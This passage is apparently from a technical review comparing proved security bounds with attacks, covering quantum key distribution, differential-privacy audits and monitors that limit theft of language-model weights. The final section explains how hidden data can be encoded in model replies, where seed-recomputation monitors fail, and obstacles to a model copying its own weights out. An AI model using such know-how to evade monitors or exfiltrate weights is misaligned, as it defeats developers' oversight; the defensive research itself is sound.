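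### Why security agencies declined the proof

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its guidance on QKD in October 2020, after requests from the agencies it serves (NSA, 2020). It does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless five limitations are overcome. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists them: QKD does not establish who is at the other end, needs special hardware, often needs trusted relay stations, is very hard to validate and is easy to disrupt.

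The point about validation matters most for safety cases. NSA calls the security of QKD "highly implementation-dependent" and says that cryptography tolerates far less error than most physical engineering does. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means little if there is a 1% chance that the detectors have an exploitable flaw. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency kept its verdict and added that a certified system can become less secure in the field. Evidence that a device matches the model can therefore go out of date even though the theorem still holds.

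Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) last set out its position in *Quantum networking technologies* on 5 August 2025. It refuses to support QKD for government or military use because QKD lacks authentication, joining quantum to ordinary equipment is complex, and devices that withstand well-funded attackers are difficult to build. It also advises organisations not to count the use of QKD as evidence when they assess the security of data in transit under its Cyber Assessment Framework. A government web page of June 2026, introducing a study by the consultancy Technopolis (2026), repeats the refusal.

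The most recent French and German position is the joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, written by Germany's BSI, France's ANSSI, and the Dutch and Swedish agencies, and dated 26 January 2024 (BSI, 2024). The four agencies consider QKD suitable only for niche uses, because of its cost and because commercial links typically reach about 100 kilometres. Beyond that, messages must pass through relay stations that hold the keys. In the earlier *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, ANSSI gave the example of using QKD as an extra layer of defence on a link between two fixed points.

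In the joint paper, ANSSI, BSI and their partners also criticised the proofs. They knew of no practical protocol with a complete written proof that allowed for lost photons, imperfect detectors and keys of finite length. Some companies had sold equipment for protocols that lacked an adequate proof and later turned out to be insecure. Four months later, in the talk *QKD security from BSI's perspective*, Hemmert (2024) asked for standard protocols with matching proofs, more research on attacks against devices, and agreed criteria for evaluating them.

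Even a perfect key protects a message only as well as the encryption that uses it. To keep the guarantee against unlimited computing power, Alice and Bob need a one-time pad, a cipher that uses up one bit of key for every bit of message. QKD generates key too slowly for that in most applications, so users feed its keys into an ordinary cipher such as AES. The joint paper points out that this voids the claim of absolute security. The theorem still holds for the key, but the secrecy of the message depends on an unproved assumption about AES.

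All these agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. Renner and Wolf reply that this replaces a proof with a guess. In 2022, the post-quantum scheme SIKE was an alternative candidate in the US competition for new standards, and within months two researchers had broken it using a single core of an ordinary computer. Renner and Wolf also think several of the NSA's complaints unfairly single out QKD, since any cryptography needs authentication and any hardware can have flaws.

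They do not dispute that the devices are weak. They rate QKD's current implementation security as "bad" and that of post-quantum cryptography as "reasonably good". For now they recommend using both, so that an eavesdropper would have to defeat the post-quantum cryptography as well as the QKD devices. KETS, a British QKD company, made a similar case in January 2026, telling SecurityBrief UK that post-quantum cryptography alone is a single point of failure (*KETS warns US on quantum plan, urges PQC plus QKD mix*, 2026).

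Recent events have given the defenders some support. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a quantum attack on certain problems of the type that the main US post-quantum standards rely on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the attack needs far more computation against the standards themselves than older attacks that are already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography while combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

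The agencies' preference is still reasonable. Researchers anywhere can test whether a mathematical problem is hard, and the answer applies to every user, whereas QKD's security depends on each detector matching its model when it is used. QKD has one lasting advantage. Eve must exploit a bad detector while Alice and Bob are making the key, but she can record a message protected by post-quantum cryptography today and wait decades for an algorithm that breaks it.

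### Replacing trust in the devices with a test

Renner and Wolf's long-term answer to the attacks is device-independent QKD, in which Alice and Bob need not know how their devices work. Each device can be treated as a box with two buttons, labelled 0 and 1, that outputs a 0 or a 1 after each press. In every round, Alice and Bob each press a button at random, and the boxes produce their outputs without communicating. If both press 1, they win when the outputs differ. Otherwise, they win when the outputs match.

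If the boxes' answers are fixed in advance, they can win with the button pairs 0-0, 0-1 and 1-0 only if all four stored answers are equal, and then they lose with 1-1. They can therefore win with at most three of the four pairs, or 75% of rounds on average. Boxes that share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked more strongly than any stored answers allow, can win about 85.4%.

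A win rate reliably above 75% therefore shows that the answers did not all exist beforehand, so Eve cannot have a complete list of them, even if she built the boxes. Physicists call this a Bell test. Stefano Pironio and colleagues showed in 2009 that, for a win rate w of at least 75%, Eve can know at most

h((1 + √((4w − 2)² − 1)) / 2)

bits about an answer. Their result applies to long runs in which she attacks every round in the same way, and later proofs cover other attacks. At 75% she may know the whole bit. The limit falls to 0.65 bits at 80%, 0.36 bits at 83% and zero at the quantum maximum.

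Lost photons make a high win rate difficult to achieve. If the boxes may skip rounds, boxes with fixed answers can produce a perfect record by skipping every round they would lose, much as the blinded detectors registered nothing whenever Bob's basis differed from Eve's. The protocol must therefore count a missing answer as an answer, and losses in a long fibre soon push the win rate below 75%. The most successful experiments instead use pairs of trapped atoms or ions, and begin a round only after a signal confirms that a pair has become entangled.

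*The future of secure communications* (2025) reviews the two experiments of this type from 2022. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026) reports the longest distances since then.

| Experiment | Distance | Running time | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2022 | 2 metres | about 8 hours | 95,000 bits, or about 3.3 per second |
| Munich, 2022 | 400 metres | 75 hours | no complete key; 0.07 bits per entangled pair if the run were endless |
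| Single atoms, 2026 | 11 kilometres of fibre | 624 hours | an estimated 0.112 bits per entangled pair, or about 0.06 per second |

The 2026 experiment also achieved a positive key rate over 100 kilometres of fibre, but only assuming an infinitely long run. At the speed reached over 11 kilometres, generating a 128-bit key takes about 36 minutes, and generating a one-time pad for a 1-megabyte file would take more than four years. Alice and Bob no longer have to assume that their sources and detectors behave correctly, because they measure a win rate in every session, but key generation is slower and the range is shorter.

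Alice and Bob can also trust some of their devices and not others. In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a scheme in which Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them that contains all the detectors. The proof holds even if Eve runs the station, so attacking the detectors doesn't help her, but Alice and Bob must still trust their photon sources.

The device-independent version still depends on some assumptions. *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) describes a design that pairs a trapped ion with a single photon sent down a fibre. The design still requires random choices independent of the devices and no unauthorised signals between the parties. The boxes also must not send their answers to Eve. A box with a hidden transmitter could win at the full quantum rate and still give away the key,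 so Alice and Bob have to solve Lampson's confinement problem for their own laboratories. The Oxford team isolated its devices, while the Munich team relied on distance.

The developer of the server with the signing key can also measure something they would otherwise have to assume, by checking every outgoing reply against the 8 permitted forms, though this slows replies somewhat. But no Bell test is possible for the server, because ordinary data can be copied without leaving a trace. A server that has already leaked its key can keep giving exactly the same replies as one that has not, so no test of those replies can replace the search for other ways the key could leak.

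## Differential privacy: a proved limit checked by attacks

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for protecting the people whose records make up a dataset. Its proofs and attacks both set limits on the same quantity, whereas the researchers who hacked quantum key distribution looked for devices that broke a proof's assumptions. A proof gives an upper limit on how much an algorithm reveals about any one person, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, either the proof or the software is wrong. No other field has compared a worst-case bound with red-teaming in this way for so long.

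Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006. Companies including Google and Meta now use it in machine learning, because a trained model can reveal records from its training data.

### What the guarantee limits

Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differs from it by the addition or removal of one person's record. A randomised algorithm M, such as a program that trains a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

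P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely without any given person's record. The term δ, typically set to about 10⁻⁵, allows for rare failures. Even with ε = 0, an algorithm that published each of 60,000 people's records with probability 10⁻⁵, and revealed nothing else, would still satisfy the definition. It would expose at least one person in about 45% of runs.

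The basic attack is membership inference, in which an attacker studies the output and guesses whether the training data included a certain record. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "yes". If the record was there, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore says that

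true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The inequality holds for every attacker, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have. An attacker who could reconstruct a whole record could also tell that it was in the data, so the inequality also limits stronger attacks such as reconstruction.

Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 1, the attack can detect at most about 0.27% of the people whose records were in the data. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the outputs for which the attacker answers "no" lowers the limit to 99.97%, which still rules out almost nothing. An ε of 8 does restrict an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of only one in a million, because the attack can then detect at most about 0.3% of members.

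The factor e^ε has the same role as 2ᵏ for a leak of k bits, so an ε of 8 corresponds to about 11.5 bits. A leak of that size can easily reveal whether a record was in the dataset, since membership is a yes-or-no fact.

### Training with noise

The usual way to train a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It uses gradients, which show how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on a given record. Each step of training works as follows:

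1. The program draws a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability.
2. It computes a gradient for each record in the batch and shortens any that exceed a set length.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to that length.
4. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and uses the result to update the model.

The length limit restricts how far one person's data can shift the sum, and the noise hides a shift of that size. The proof bounds the leak from a single step, then combines these bounds across all steps.

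Noise makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Models trained without differential privacy classify more than 99% of them correctly. With ε near 1, the best private result the paper cites is 60%, and passing 80% took an ε of about 8. Developers who want a useful model therefore often accept a guarantee that rules out very little, and hope that the real leak is much smaller than the proof allows.

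### Turning an attack into a lower limit

A privacy audit uses the inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves certain error rates, then

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

The auditor can only estimate the two rates, so an honest audit uses the least favourable values within a confidence interval.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21, with δ = 10⁻⁵, for a model that recognised 98.9% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. That would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit had five steps:

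1. The auditors made a canary, a record planted because it should be easy to detect. They gave an image of a digit the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner, after trying 25 images to find the most exposed one.
2. They trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and measured each model's loss on the canary, meaning how badly its prediction fitted the label. A model that has memorised the canary has a low loss. They chose the threshold that best separated the two groups, then discarded these models so that the choice could not bias the result.
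3. They trained 100,000 new models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The loss fell below the threshold for 4,922 of the models with the canary and 174 of those without.
4. They calculated Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for proportions. The true-positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491% and the false-positive rate below 0.274%, with less than a one-in-10-billion chance of error.
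5. The formula then gives ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274), or just over 2.79.

At the measured false-positive rate of 0.174%, the claimed ε of 0.21 would allow a true-positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but the attack achieved 4.9%. The true ε was therefore more than ten times the claimed value.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The program limited each record's gradient after dividing it by the batch size, but calculated the noise as if the division came afterwards. This made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size, which was 4,096. The audit refuted the software's published guarantee but did not show any error in the theorem. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private-training programs with very similar mistakes.

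They trained 200,000 models, but estimate that 1,000, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. A small test can therefore expose a large gap between a proof and the software meant to implement it. But a failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible record and they tested only one.

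### A division that the proofs left out

Dividing by the batch size is also a problem for the theory. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) points out that the usual proofs analyse the noisy sum of gradients, whereas most programs divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size before releasing it. If the divisor depends on the number of records, it can itself reveal whether someone's record is present.

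If every step uses all N records, adding one person changes the divisor from N to N + 1, which shrinks every noise value very slightly. An attacker can learn almost nothing from one value, but a model with millions of parameters has millions of them. For Gaussian noise, the shrinkage becomes noticeable in one step at roughly N²/2 parameters, which is 500,000 for 1,000 records and 1.8 billion for 60,000.

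Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee for a step weakens as the number of parameters grows, whereas the usual analysis gives the same guarantee for a model of any size. In one comparison, the usual analysis implied that an attacker who detects half the members must have a false-positive rate above 40%, but the corrected analysis allows a rate below 20%.

They prove a violation only when every training step uses every record. With random batches, they show only a possible violation, since their new guarantee may overstate the leakage. They also audited the training steps of four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and measured more leakage than the older analysis permits. These audits used small datasets, where the effect is largest, because larger ones would have required too much computation.

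The finding is a good reason to check what a program divides by, but it does not undermine private training in general. If the developer fixes the divisor in advance, regardless of the dataset, an attacker can undo the division and learns nothing from it, so the older proof applies.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training a large model thousands of times for an audit is impractical, so in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) plant many canaries in a single run. They toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model, and guess which canaries were included, abstaining when the evidence is weak. If δ = 0, each guess about an algorithm with privacy parameter ε is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. If more guesses are right than chance could plausibly explain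 at a given value of ε, the auditor can reject that value.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the auditors could see the model after every step and choose the canaries' gradients. For proved upper limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. A reader might conclude that the actual leak is about half the proved limit.

A calculation in the same paper shows why that would be premature. Steinke and colleagues considered an idealised algorithm that handles 100,000 records separately, publishing +1 or −1 for each, depending on whether the record is included, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε is 4.38. Their method's best lower limit was 2.675, with 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. Since 4.38 is exact, the whole gap comes from the audit, much of it because the method has to allow for strange algorithms that concentrate their rare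 failures in a few disastrous runs.

A better attack would not always close such a gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three algorithms with no privacy guarantee at all, on which even the best possible one-run auditor does little better than guess:

- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns about that record but has to guess about many others.
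- An algorithm publishes the entire dataset with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If p is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%. The server that prints its whole key in 1% of runs would escape most single-run audits in the same way.
- An algorithm takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but the auditor knows none of them.

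An audit with enough separate runs would eventually expose all three. Keinan and colleagues think interference between records, as in the odd-or-even example, is a particular obstacle for DP-SGD because each step adds many people's gradients together.

### A filter that left the proof unchanged

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed that a developer can greatly reduce the audited ε without changing the proved one. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes the records with the most extreme gradients in each category after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The filter removed five images per category per epoch, for a total of 8.3% of the training data in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10.

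The proof still works because each record's score depends only on that record and on the current model, which the privacy guarantee already covers. Suppose the scores in one dataset are 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a second dataset also contains a canary with a score of 10. Removing the top record from each leaves 7, 5 and 3 in the first, and 9, 7, 5 and 3 in the second. The datasets still differ by one record, as the standard proof requires, but that record is now the one with a score of 9 instead of the canary. The filter therefore neither weakens nor strengthens the proved privacy guarantee. This argument would not apply to a filter that compared records with an average over the dataset.

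Modi and colleagues tested three kinds of canary at a proved ε of 10. For each audit, they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. The table gives the audited ε without and with the filter.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to make the model misclassify it | 1.14 → 0.07 | 3.03 → 0 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 → 0 | 2.45 → 0.69 |
| Image built from the pattern that varies least in the data | 2.93 → 0 | 3.46 → 0 |

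For a blank image on MNIST, the audited ε fell from 3.71 to 0. With 1,000 models instead of 400, it fell from 4.01 to 0.09. A wider set of 25 comparisons also covered purchase records and proved ε values from 2 to 10. In 24 of them, the filter reduced test accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. In the other, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The audited ε rose slightly in three of the 25 comparisons, possibly by chance.

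These values rely on two common statistical shortcuts. The auditors chose the best threshold using the same models they then evaluated, and they assumed that the attacker's error rates follow a curve derived from two Gaussian distributions. Both shortcuts tend to raise the audited ε, so they don't exaggerate the filter's protection, but they do make the values without the filter look more certain than they are. With separate models for choosing the threshold and ordinary confidence intervals, the blank-image audit gives 0.18 without the filter and 0 with it. Most of the other formal results are at or near zero even without the filter. The 1,000-model audit is more informative, giving 0.89 without the filter and 0 with it.

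Much of this is due to the number of models. With 200 models of each kind, an attack that never makes a mistake can certify an ε of only about 4 at 95% confidence. Certifying an ε of 10 without the Gaussian shortcut would take more than 80,000 models of each kind.

### How the attacker's access changes the gap

The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model after every training step and can choose the canary's gradient. A more typical attacker sees only the finished model and can at most contribute a record, such as an image, from which the developer's software computes the gradient. The theorem gives the same ε for both, although the typical attacker may learn much less.

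When auditors have the same access as the powerful attacker, their lower limits for ordinary DP-SGD come close to the proved value, within 30% in some studies that Modi and colleagues cite. The bound therefore can't be tightened much for that attacker. Later studies got nearly tight results for some attackers who see only the final model, although these also relied on the statistical shortcuts.

The filter does much worse against an attacker who controls gradients. Modi and colleagues planted 500 identical canaries with gradients just below the level at which the filter removes them, and the audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. This is consistent with the proved ε of 10 because the audited value covers the whole group of canaries, and the theorem allows a far larger leak for a group.

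Another attack uses the filter to make the data less private. The attacker plants 500 canaries that push the model in one direction and 600 weaker ones that together push it equally hard in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups largely cancel out, and the audited group ε is 4.43. An attacker who knows the filter's settings can make it remove only the 500 stronger canaries. The other 600 then push the model unopposed, and the audited group ε rises to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack with inputs alone, because they could not control the size of the resulting gradients throughout training.

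A developer can deny attackers these powers by computing all gradients itself and publishing only the final model. The safety case would then have to include both precautions as conditions, because an ε audited against an attacker without these powers does not hold without them, although the proved ε does. For example, if users' phones compute some of the gradients, a malicious user could directly choose the gradients their phone sends.

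### A loose bound or blind audits

The fall to near zero has two possible explanations when an attacker sees only the final model and contributes only records. The bound may be loose, so that filtered training leaks much less than an ε of 10 allows. Or the audits may miss a large leak that some other record or attack would reveal, because they plant conspicuous records, which the filter removes.

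Several results support the view that the bound is loose. Modi and colleagues tried to design canaries that would evade the filter, but the filter still removed them, on average no later than about the 17th of 100 epochs. They also audited every ordinary image in the MNIST training data, in case removing the canary had exposed another image. None came close to the original canary's ε, and when they used separate models to choose the attack, the highest ε was zero. Theorists have also shown that hiding the intermediate models strengthens privacy in certain settings.

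But researchers developed nearly all existing audits for ordinary DP-SGD, so nobody has spent years attacking the filter. A defence can seem safer than it is when few attacks have been designed for it. HAMP, an earlier defence with no privacy proof, disguised how confident a model was in its answers. In 2024, Michael Aerni and colleagues broke it with an attack that uses only the answer the model chooses. When Modi and colleagues repeated the attack, it detected 28.5% of the planted records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Against their filter, used without any privacy noise, it detected 0.95%, which is far lower than for HAMP but still more than nine times the false-positive rate.

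The audits cannot settle whether the proved bound is loose or the attacks are too weak, because each audit gives only a lower limit on ε. An audited value of zero is compatible with any true ε from 0 to 10. Both explanations could be partly right. If the true value were 3, the bound would be loose and the audits would still be missing a substantial leak. A stronger attack could reveal leakage that the audits missed. Showing that the bound is loose would take a better proof for this particular attacker, and Modi and colleagues hope that repeated failures to break the filter will encourage theorists to look for one.

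### Reporting an audited ε

Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited ε as well as the proved one. This has some appeal when the proved ε is large. At ε = 10, the theorem allows an attack to detect 99.995% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it does little to help a developer choose between two models that share that guarantee. An audit can also account for what a realistic attacker sees. If developers compete to lower the audited ε, auditors also have a reason to invent attacks for algorithms other than ordinary DP-SGD.

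A developer who designs for the known audits may defeat them without protecting anyone. Modi and colleagues accept that the audited ε does not guarantee protection against other attacks and will change as researchers find new ones. A proved ε can also be wrong, as the faulty code and the missing division show, but a new attack cannot raise it if the proof and the software are correct.

An audited value also depends on which record the auditor tests. In one experiment, Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that each category had a common colour and a rare one. Without the filter, the audited ε was 0.04 for a record in the common colour and 1.15 for one in the rare colour. A developer who tested only typical records would have missed most of the measured leak. The filter also removed rare-colour records more often than common-colour ones. When rare-colour records made up 0.5% of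 a category, the filter removed all of them, and the model became less accurate for that group.

A developer should therefore report the audited ε next to the proved one, and describe the canaries, the attacker's access, the number of models and the statistical method. The proof may not apply and the audit may miss something, so both have to be weighed, and the weight the audit deserves depends heavily on the proved value. If the proof gives ε = 1 and a strong audit gives 0.6, the privacy claim rests on the proof, and the audit is a check on the software. Any claim of strong privacy rests almost entirely on the audit if the proof gives ε = 10 and the audit gives zero.

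## Limiting how fast a model's weights can leave a server

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about the people in its training data. An attacker may instead want the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Limiting the number of bits that can leak suits this threat unusually well because the weights are such a large amount of data.

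### Turning size into time

A 1-terabyte model takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. If at most B bits can leave the server each second, copying the model takes at least 8 × 10¹²/B seconds. That is a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, 93 days at 1 megabit per second, and about 250,000 years at the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second.

The limit has to cover all the developer's servers together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. This attacker would need 93 days if the servers shared a limit of 1 megabit per second, but only 13 minutes if each server had its own limit of that size.

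In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was using "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would cause unusually heavy traffic, which security systems could detect and block. In the accompanying full report, Anthropic called the controls experimental. It expected the limits to become so low eventually that even an attacker who had taken over a large part of its systems would struggle to steal the weights undetected. It also said that it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

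In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic counted the same limits among the obstacles to its model Claude Opus 4.6 copying its own weights out. According to the report, the company's security programme is not meant to stop nation-state attackers or insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. These descriptions give no figure in bits per second, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

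A service that answers customers cannot block all outgoing traffic. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out "1000Gb" a day, and estimate that a thief could copy the model in about a day. That estimate is right only if "Gb" means gigabytes, which is probably what they meant, since they assume 1 terabyte of text a day elsewhere. If it has its usual meaning of gigabits, the theft would take eight days. Either way, a limit high enough to serve customers would still let a thief copy the model within days. Rinberg and colleagues therefore try to reduce the share of the permitted traffic that a thief can use.

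### Recomputing replies from the same seed

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers. These numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always produce the same reply. An attacker who controls the server can hide data in the reply by choosing different tokens. Anyone with the seed and a clean copy of the model can recompute the original reply and find the tokens that differ.

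Honest servers also depart from it sometimes. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points the replies reached, the same token always came next, while about 5% had two possible next tokens and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, on their own system, the same token always came next at 99.8% of points.

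Their proposed system works as follows:

1. A gateway between the server and the outside world records every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A separate verification server draws a random sample of these records and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model. It can process a finished reply in a single pass, which is several times cheaper than writing one.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it with that seed.
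4. If too many tokens score badly, the security team investigates.

To avoid detection, hidden data must then fit within the variation that honest rounding could explain.

### The theorem and its proof

Rinberg and colleagues describe weight theft as a game. A random string of n bits stands for the weights. An attacker on the server knows the string and a seed, and sends a reply of ℓ tokens. An accomplice outside, who also knows the seed, tries to reconstruct the string from the reply. The attacker loses if a monitor flags the reply.

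If an honest server with that seed would produce the reply with probability p, the reply's surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits. The monitor flags any reply whose surprisal is τ bits per token or more. According to the main theorem, an attacker can get at most τ bits per token past this monitor. In symbols,

P(the accomplice recovers the string and the monitor flags nothing) ≤ 2^(ℓτ) / 2ⁿ.

The proof works by counting the replies that escape the flag. An honest server would produce each of these replies with probability greater than 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(ℓτ) such replies, and the accomplice can receive at most that many different messages. The 30-bit limit on the signing key came from the same kind of count. If τ is 0.08, a 500-token reply can carry at most 40 bits.

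This bound on the attacker holds for any encoding and any amount of computing power. It is probably not very loose. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn, which implies that if ordinary cryptography works, an attacker can hide messages in honest variation so well that no practical monitor will detect them.

The theorem also limits false alarms, but that half has no practical use. It caps the share of honest replies that the monitor flags at

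|T|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ),

where |T| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is below 1 only if τ is greater than log₂|T|, or about 16 bits. At that setting the leak limit is vacuous, because no token can carry more than log₂|T| bits anyway. At any stricter setting the cap on false alarms is vacuous instead. Only measurements can show whether a strict monitor would wrongly flag honest replies.

Two further theorems cover an accomplice who does not know the seed. Both assume that the attacker can choose among q tokens at a fraction p of positions and has no choice elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 2% and q = 2, based on their experiments. If the attacker has no time to search through many possible replies, one theorem gives a limit slightly above p log₂ q, which is 0.02 bits per token for these values.

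The other theorem, for a design in which a trusted system releases the random numbers one token at a time, contains a faulty formula. For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − h(p), where h is the function from the key-rate formula for quantum key distribution. It therefore allows one bit per token when p is 0, even though the attacker then has no choice, and zero bits when p is one half, even though the attacker then often has a choice. The main theorem does not depend on this formula.

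### What the limit assumes

The main theorem protects a real service only under these conditions:

- Replies are the only way out. The analysis excludes signals in the timing of replies, physical theft, stolen backups and uploads from a developer's computer. Every reply must also match a recorded request.
- The verification server runs the correct code and does not leak the weights itself.
- The record of prompts, replies and seeds is complete, and nobody can alter it.
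- The attacker cannot predict or influence which replies the verification server will check.
- The random numbers come from a trusted source, and the attacker cannot choose the seeds.

The formal game also treats the function that turns seeds into random numbers as perfectly random, a common idealisation in cryptography. The counting proof does not rely on this assumption, but the proofs for an accomplice without the seed do. Those proofs also require the seed to have more bits than the reply.

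The paper's description of the attacker allows outsiders to choose seeds, but its appendix on trust forbids this. A safety case should follow the appendix, because the choice of seed could carry data, and recomputing the reply would reveal nothing unusual. The developer would have to refuse seeds from customers and limit how often the server can restart a reply.

Two kinds of theft remain possible even if every condition holds. If the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, a clean copy will produce the same reply, so the monitor will detect no difference. A competitor can also train a new model on the replies to imitate the original without copying its weights.

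Another gap is that random checking fails when an attacker can get everything out in a single action, as Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who wants only the signing key may need just one reply, and if the verification server checks 1% of traffic, that reply has a 99% chance of leaving unchecked. Random checking works well against the theft of weights, which takes a huge number of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

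### Measurements on four open models

To estimate how much an attacker could send in practice, Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated replies of up to 500 tokens. They then counted how many tokens the monitor would have accepted at each position, without simulating an attack. The logarithm of that count is the most information an attacker could send at that position.

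Nobody knows the exact probability that an honest server will choose a given token, so the scores are estimates that assume a particular pattern of rounding errors. On the largest model, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check. A token with a bad score is "suspicious" if it is among the tokens the model ranked highest, and "dangerous" otherwise. If the cutoff is the top 8 tokens, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits of information.

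For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the monitor would limit an attacker to less than 0.5% of what they could send without it. They put the unmonitored maximum at about 16 bits per token, so the limit is roughly 0.08 bits per token. On this basis they claim a slowdown of more than 200 times, which would extend a one-day theft to over 200 days. However, an attacker using all 16 bits would be sending gibberish, which much simpler filters could catch. The slowdown is smaller for an attacker who already has to write plausible text.

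The paper gives the false-positive rate as "< 10⁻²" (below 1%) in its abstract but as "10⁻²%" (0.01%) in its list of contributions. The second is probably correct, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent. Because the rate applies to each token, over 99% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm at 1%, compared with about 5% at 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte replies would have false alarms in about 24 million replies a day if it checked them all.

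The 0.5% figure is a test result, not a worst-case bound. The counting argument holds for any rule for accepting or rejecting tokens, even one based on poor estimates. But the number of acceptable tokens is an average over ordinary prompts and honest replies, and an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues call the effect of such prompts an open question. Their average also reflects honest traffic in which fewer than 0.5% of tokens were suspicious. An attacker could send many more suspicious tokens, and the researchers leave the developer to decide how many should raise an alarm.

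### Adding up evidence over many replies

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr published a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, which gives a rule for combining weak evidence. They look for replies that contain a wrong token where the right one should have won by a clear margin, and they use seven thresholds for that margin. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

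The thresholds come from 125 honest replies. Another 125 are used to calculate an upper limit q on how often an honest reply crosses each threshold. For each threshold, the monitor keeps a score that behaves like a gambler's fortune. The score starts at 1, and the monitor sets a stake λ before each reply. It multiplies the score by 1 + λ(1 − q) if the reply crosses the threshold and by 1 − λq if it doesn't.

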